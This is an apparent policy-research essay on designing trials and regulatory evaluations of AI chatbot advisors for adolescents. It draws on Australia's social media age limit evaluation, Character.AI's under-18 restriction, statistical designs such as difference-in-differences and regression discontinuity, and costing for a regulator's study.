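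No company should assign teenagers to an advisor that it believes will damage them. A trial is justified only when it is unclear which version is better, as it is with direct and ask-first advice. Asking first may build judgment, or it may wear out a tired 14-year-old who needs a plain answer. Teenagers in the direct arm would also get roughly the advice that millions already get, so joining the trial adds little risk.

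To study how sycophancy affects 13-year-olds, researchers can make the ordinary advisor less sycophantic for half the participants. This is ethically very different from making it more sycophantic. Likewise, a company may delay a study tool or a memory feature for a holdout group, but not a crisis referral.

In practice, companies change their AI advisors for everyone at once. This exposes far more children to a change with uncertain effects than an experiment would, and it leaves no comparison group to show whether the change hurt them. Some people will object to any experiment on children, but that objection would carry more weight if the alternative were to leave the advisors unchanged.

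An independent board should be able to stop the trial. It would see reports of self-harm and other emergencies as they arrive, and staff would help any participant in danger, regardless of arm. The board would also compare the main outcomes at 3 and 6 months. Testing at both points and again at the end, each time with the usual 5% threshold, would raise the risk of a false alarm to roughly 10%, so the board needs stricter thresholds for the first two tests. It could reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop because one version looks better.

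### Who controls the results?

Only the company can randomly assign users to different versions of its product and see every conversation, but it stands to lose money if the results are bad. Company research can still be candid. Sharma, the Claude study's lead author, worked at Anthropic, and the finding about thumbs-up ratings is awkward for any company that trains its models on users' approval. Akbulut and colleagues registered their plans in advance and reported several null results. But readers can't tell what a company studied and didn't publish.

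OpenAI has begun to fund independent research on adolescents' use of AI. It invited proposals in September 2026, with a particular focus on social and emotional development. SmarterArticles reports that the programme offers $5 million in all and up to $1 million per project. A panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts, with advisers, chooses the projects. OpenAI encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it, and it doesn't ask them to pre-register. It also wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, a few months after notifying applicants, which is too soon for a long study to show much. Even the largest grant wouldn't fund a large study for long. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid each participant $100 for 28 days, and at that rate 4,200 adolescents would cost $420,000 for the first month alone.

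In November, OpenAI committed another $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, on terms that look better. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish negative and inconclusive findings. But the money supports shared tools for measuring risks and benefits, and the announcement doesn't mention letting researchers randomise ChatGPT's features.

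A contract could divide the work of the 12-month trial. The company would build the two advisors and deliver the logs. A university team would hold the random assignments, register the analysis beforehand and publish the result whatever it was. The company could have 30 days to check the paper for private data or security problems, but no power to block it. A second team should then rerun the analysis from the original records. The company would still have produced the logs, and an error in which version each teenager received could hide a real effect.

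## What studies could a regulator run?

A company can compare two versions of its own chatbot, but only a government can change the rules for every service at once. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that trials of individuals measure the effects of a few people briefly quitting social media, whereas a law could keep a whole generation from joining until they are much older. A regulator that restricts AI advisors could learn a lot from how Australia is studying its under-16 limit on social media.

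### Australia's evaluation

Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. In the weeks before the law took effect, the online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. Its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes follow-up surveys after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The outcomes include well-being, family conflict and, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, help-seeking.

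The survey before the law is the most valuable part, because nobody can collect it later. The optional parts have attracted few families. eSafety invited 3,036 of the children to install an app that tracks their phone use, and 127 were still using it at the end of May 2026. Only 443 families completed the paperwork to link their answers to school test results, and 283 did so for health records. The tracking app logs which apps a child opens and for how long, but not what the child does in them, such as what she asks ChatGPT.

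Dropout is a bigger problem. eSafety expects to lose about half the families at each survey and to finish with 450 to 560 pairs. Some families came from a panel whose members were invited at random, and the rest came from commercial panels. The Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), a technical report by the organisation running the surveys, estimates that 78% of families from the random panel will still be answering after two years, compared with 8% from the commercial panels. At those rates, a study that started with 1,000 families from the random panel would finish with 780, while one that started with 4,000 from commercial panels would finish with 320. eSafety says it couldn't recruit enough families at random before the law took effect, which is a good reason to start recruiting earlier.

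The evaluation also has no comparison group, because the law applies to the whole country. eSafety plans to compare children who follow the restrictions with those who don't, but other factors, such as strict parenting, could explain any differences between them.

### The first results

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed before the law and again about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Among children who still had an account, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

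Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress, well-being and frequency of AI chatbot use did not change significantly. These results are very little evidence of what an effective restriction would do, because so few children stopped using the platforms. If 4.4% of the children stopped and their well-being rose by 0.2 standard deviations, the average across all children would rise by only about 0.009 standard deviations, less than a tenth of what a survey of 803 children can reliably detect.

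Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose early on from 23% to 33%. Parents may have assumed that the law was working, or children may have started hiding their use. A limit on AI advisors could have the same side effect, and teenagers who aren't supposed to be using a chatbot may be less willing to seek their parents' help when it gives them bad advice.

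eSafety carried out its six-month survey in June and July 2026 but had not published the results by early December.

### What can a short pilot establish?

The British government tested restrictions with families before announcing its own ban. Savanta interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents, then asked some of the families to follow one of three restrictions during May 2026: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or removing the apps. A control group changed nothing.

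The study couldn't have estimated effects reliably. Families' preferences influenced which group they joined, some switched to an easier restriction, and nobody monitored the phones. The month included a school holiday, and the government announced its ban before Savanta had finished the second round of interviews. The teenagers were also cutting back while their friends carried on as usual. The IRL trial in Bradford reduces this problem by restricting whole year groups.

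Such a pilot can still show whether a rule is workable for families and what problems it causes. The curfew was the easiest to enforce, and the 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance. Some parents accidentally locked the whole phone, and some teenagers lost videos they used for revision. Many participants were frustrated in the first week and calmer afterwards, so a one-week trial could make a rule look worse than it is.

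A month-long pilot of limits on AI advisors could reveal problems such as a block on personal advice that also stops a teenager from discussing a novel for school, but it couldn't show whether the limits improve judgment over a year.

### Comparing places with and without a rule

When a rule starts in some places before others, researchers can use a difference-in-differences design:

Effect of the rule = (change where the rule applies) − (change where it does not)

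One state might require chatbots to suggest talking to someone when a teenager keeps returning to the same worry. Researchers could survey teenagers with a serious problem in that state and a neighbouring one, before the rule starts and a year after.

| Told an adult about the problem | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| State without it | 49% | 52% | +3 points |

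The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. Looking only at the first state would have doubled it.

The calculation assumes that the two states would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the states were changing at the same rate before the rule. If the first state had already been gaining three points a year on its neighbour, the rule probably did nothing. This check needs at least two surveys before the rule starts, and eSafety had only one.

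Two states are also too few. If the first state hired more school counsellors that year, the estimate would include their effect as well as the chatbot rule's. With ten states in each group, one state's counsellors would affect the estimate much less. The samples also need to be large. If each survey used a new sample of 1,000 teenagers in each state, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 9 points. Narrowing it to two points either side of the estimate would take about 9,600 teenagers per state per survey.

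When no other place is suitable for comparison, researchers sometimes compare age groups. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them about three months after. Daily social media use fell from 77.7% to 69.3% among those who were 14 or 15 at the second survey and rose from 80.0% to 88.7% among those who were 16 or over. The difference in differences is −8.4 − 8.7 = −17.1 percentage points, which looks like a large effect.

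About half of this estimated effect comes from the rise among the older group, though. If daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have stayed level without the law, the true effect is about eight points. Some of the older group had only recently turned 16, so the rise may partly reflect teenagers opening accounts once they were allowed to. Barnes and colleagues instead judged the law by comparing people close to the age limit.

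### Comparing people on either side of an age limit

A teenager a week short of 16 is much like one who turned 16 last week, except that the law restricts only the younger one's accounts. A regression discontinuity design uses this similarity. Researchers fit one line to the results of people below the limit and another to those above it, then measure the gap where the lines meet the limit:

Effect at the limit = (predicted outcome just below it) − (predicted outcome just above it)

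Suppose a country bars under-18s from companion chatbots, and researchers score willingness to ask an adult for help from 0 to 100. They find:

Score below 18 = 62 + 4 × (age − 18)

Score above 18 = 59 + 4 × (age − 18)

At exactly 18, the lines give 62 with the restriction and 59 without it, so the restriction raises willingness by 3 points. Because willingness also rises with age, comparing the average 17-year-old (about 60) with the average 18-year-old (about 61) would wrongly make the restriction look slightly harmful.

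This design needs many people close to the age limit. For daily use, Barnes and colleagues analyzed 49 adolescents within about seven months below 16 and 38 within about seven months above it. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to 83, which is compatible with almost any effect in either direction. They had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, which would have required a very effective law.

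People also grow out of an age limit. This problem matters more for AI advisors, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. A girl who turned 18 last week has had only a week of access. Comparing her with someone a week short of 18 can show whether access changes what people do straight away, but not how years of advice affect their judgment. The estimate also applies only to people near the limit, and a 13-year-old might react differently.

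### Would these designs work for Character.AI?

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A regulator could study whether those teenagers then turned to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

The company made the change everywhere at once, so researchers have no unaffected region for a difference-in-differences comparison. They could compare users aged 16 and 17 with users aged 18 and 19, who kept their access. But many 18-year-olds have just left home or started university, which could affect how lonely they are and whom they ask for help. The first survey would also have to predate the company's announcement in late October, because the company began limiting teenagers' chat time before the full restriction.

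A regression discontinuity at 18 would avoid comparing such different groups. But OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT, released in August 2026, also ends at 18. Any later gap at that age could come from either company's rule or from leaving school.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people can easily sign up to Character.AI with a false age. AEI's *Identifying under 16s for social media management the Australian way* describes a trial in which automated age estimation had continuing problems with people aged 16 to 20, the range that matters most for limits at 16 or 18. Researchers should therefore get dates of birth from parents or schools. If they used the ages on accounts, a 17-year-old attached enough to a chatbot to lie about her age would count as an adult. The remaining under-18s would then look less dependent, making the restriction seem to have worked.

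**Switching.** A boy who loses access to Character.AI may move to ChatGPT, a less cautious companion app or his brother's account. The study would then measure the effect of the restriction, including any switching, rather than the effect of no longer getting AI advice. Researchers need to ask participants about every chatbot they use, and should also ask what they have lost. In the Reddit posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues, some users objected that restrictions aimed at sexual content also removed comfort and creative play.

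**Simultaneous changes.** Character.AI's restriction came two weeks before Australia's social media limit. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the limit began, while only 8% to 12% said they had spent more. Character.AI's restriction is at least as plausible an explanation for this as the social media limit. The restriction also took effect during eSafety's first survey, so some children answered before it and others after.

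California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would be even harder to evaluate. Since January 2026, it has required chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing conversations. Researchers could compare California with other states, but that comparison would fail if companies found it simpler to show the reminder to everyone. Few teenagers would see the reminder if three-hour sessions are as rare on other chatbots as OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, so researchers who found no effect could conclude almost nothing about stronger rules.

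### What data can the law obtain?

Surveys can't show what a chatbot told a teenager, so a regulator also needs data from companies. Three existing measures provide some, but none was designed for a study like this.

| Measure | Services covered | Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Internal data for research on systemic risks | Approved researchers |
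| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Chatbots from Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Answers about safety testing, age limits and use of data | The commission |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots offered in California | Yearly count of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | A state office, which publishes the data |

The European law is the most useful for independent researchers. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply through a national regulator for data that a platform doesn't publish. An AI advisor built into a designated platform such as Snapchat may be covered, but a separate chatbot app isn't unless the European Commission has designated it. Character.AI had only about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, well short of the threshold for designation. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million in the EU, but designating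 it as a search engine might not give researchers access to conversations in which a teenager asks for advice without searching the web. The law gives researchers only data that a company already holds, so they would still need surveys.

The Federal Trade Commission sent its orders to seven companies in September 2025, but not to others such as the maker of Replika. It can demand internal documents, including unpublished tests, but outside researchers don't get access to them. A similar inquiry into social media and video services took from December 2020 to September 2024 to produce a report.

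SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may count, since many people use it for company, but that depends on how courts read the definition. Companies' yearly reports, due from July 2027, will include a count of crisis referrals, which is hard to interpret by itself. If a company's total doubles, its users may be in more distress, its software may detect distress better, or it may have more users. The law doesn't require companies to report how many of the users referred were adolescents or whether any of them got help.

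### A minimum evaluation package

Before a new restriction or a major change to AI advisors for adolescents, a regulator could require the following:

- **A staggered start.** The rule begins in a random half of regions a year before the rest, unless a delay would leave adolescents exposed to a known serious danger.
- **Two surveys beforehand.** The second takes place at the same time of year as the main follow-up. In Australia, children reported more homework three months after the law began, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays.
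- **Follow-up after 6, 12 and 24 months.** The 12-month survey provides the main result, because after that every region has the rule.
- **The three outcomes from the 12-month company trial.** They cover handling a new dilemma without AI, telling a person about a problem, and telling sound advice from unsound.
- **Company records.** Companies supply a dated list of changes to each chatbot, the error rates of their age checks and, for participants who agree, labels showing the topic of each conversation and whether the chatbot suggested talking to someone.
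- **Independent analysis.** A university team analyses and publishes the results, on the same terms as in the company trial. eSafety's agreements already let its academic partners publish without its approval, although it leads the evaluation of a law that it also enforces.

A regulator should recruit participants through schools. Researchers often find 13- to 15-year-olds by advertising on social media, and O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) warn in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that the age limit will make this harder. Recruiting through a chatbot would also become harder if a rule barred teenagers from using it.

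A reasonable study size would be 6,000 adolescents, with 300 in each of 20 regions. If a quarter drop out and regions differ only slightly, the 12-month comparison could detect an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.09 standard deviations.

*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Australian study, is a useful guide to the cost of paying participants. It offers up to A$190 to each adolescent and A$55 to each parent for four rounds of questionnaires, tasks and short daily surveys. At the same rate, five rounds with 6,000 adolescent-parent pairs would cost at most about A$1.8 million. Supervised testing would add A$3 million if it costs A$100 per adolescent per round. A team of eight for three years, at A$150,000 each per year, would add A$3.6 million. The total of about A$8.4 million is roughly a sixth of the maximum fine for a single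 company under Australia's social media law.

A regulator with less money should drop phone tracking and links to health records first, since few Australian families agreed to them. It could also test only a random third of participants under supervision, although smaller effects on judgment would then be harder to detect. Dropping the early surveys or the staggered start would save money too, but the regulator might then spend several million dollars without learning whether its rule had worked.
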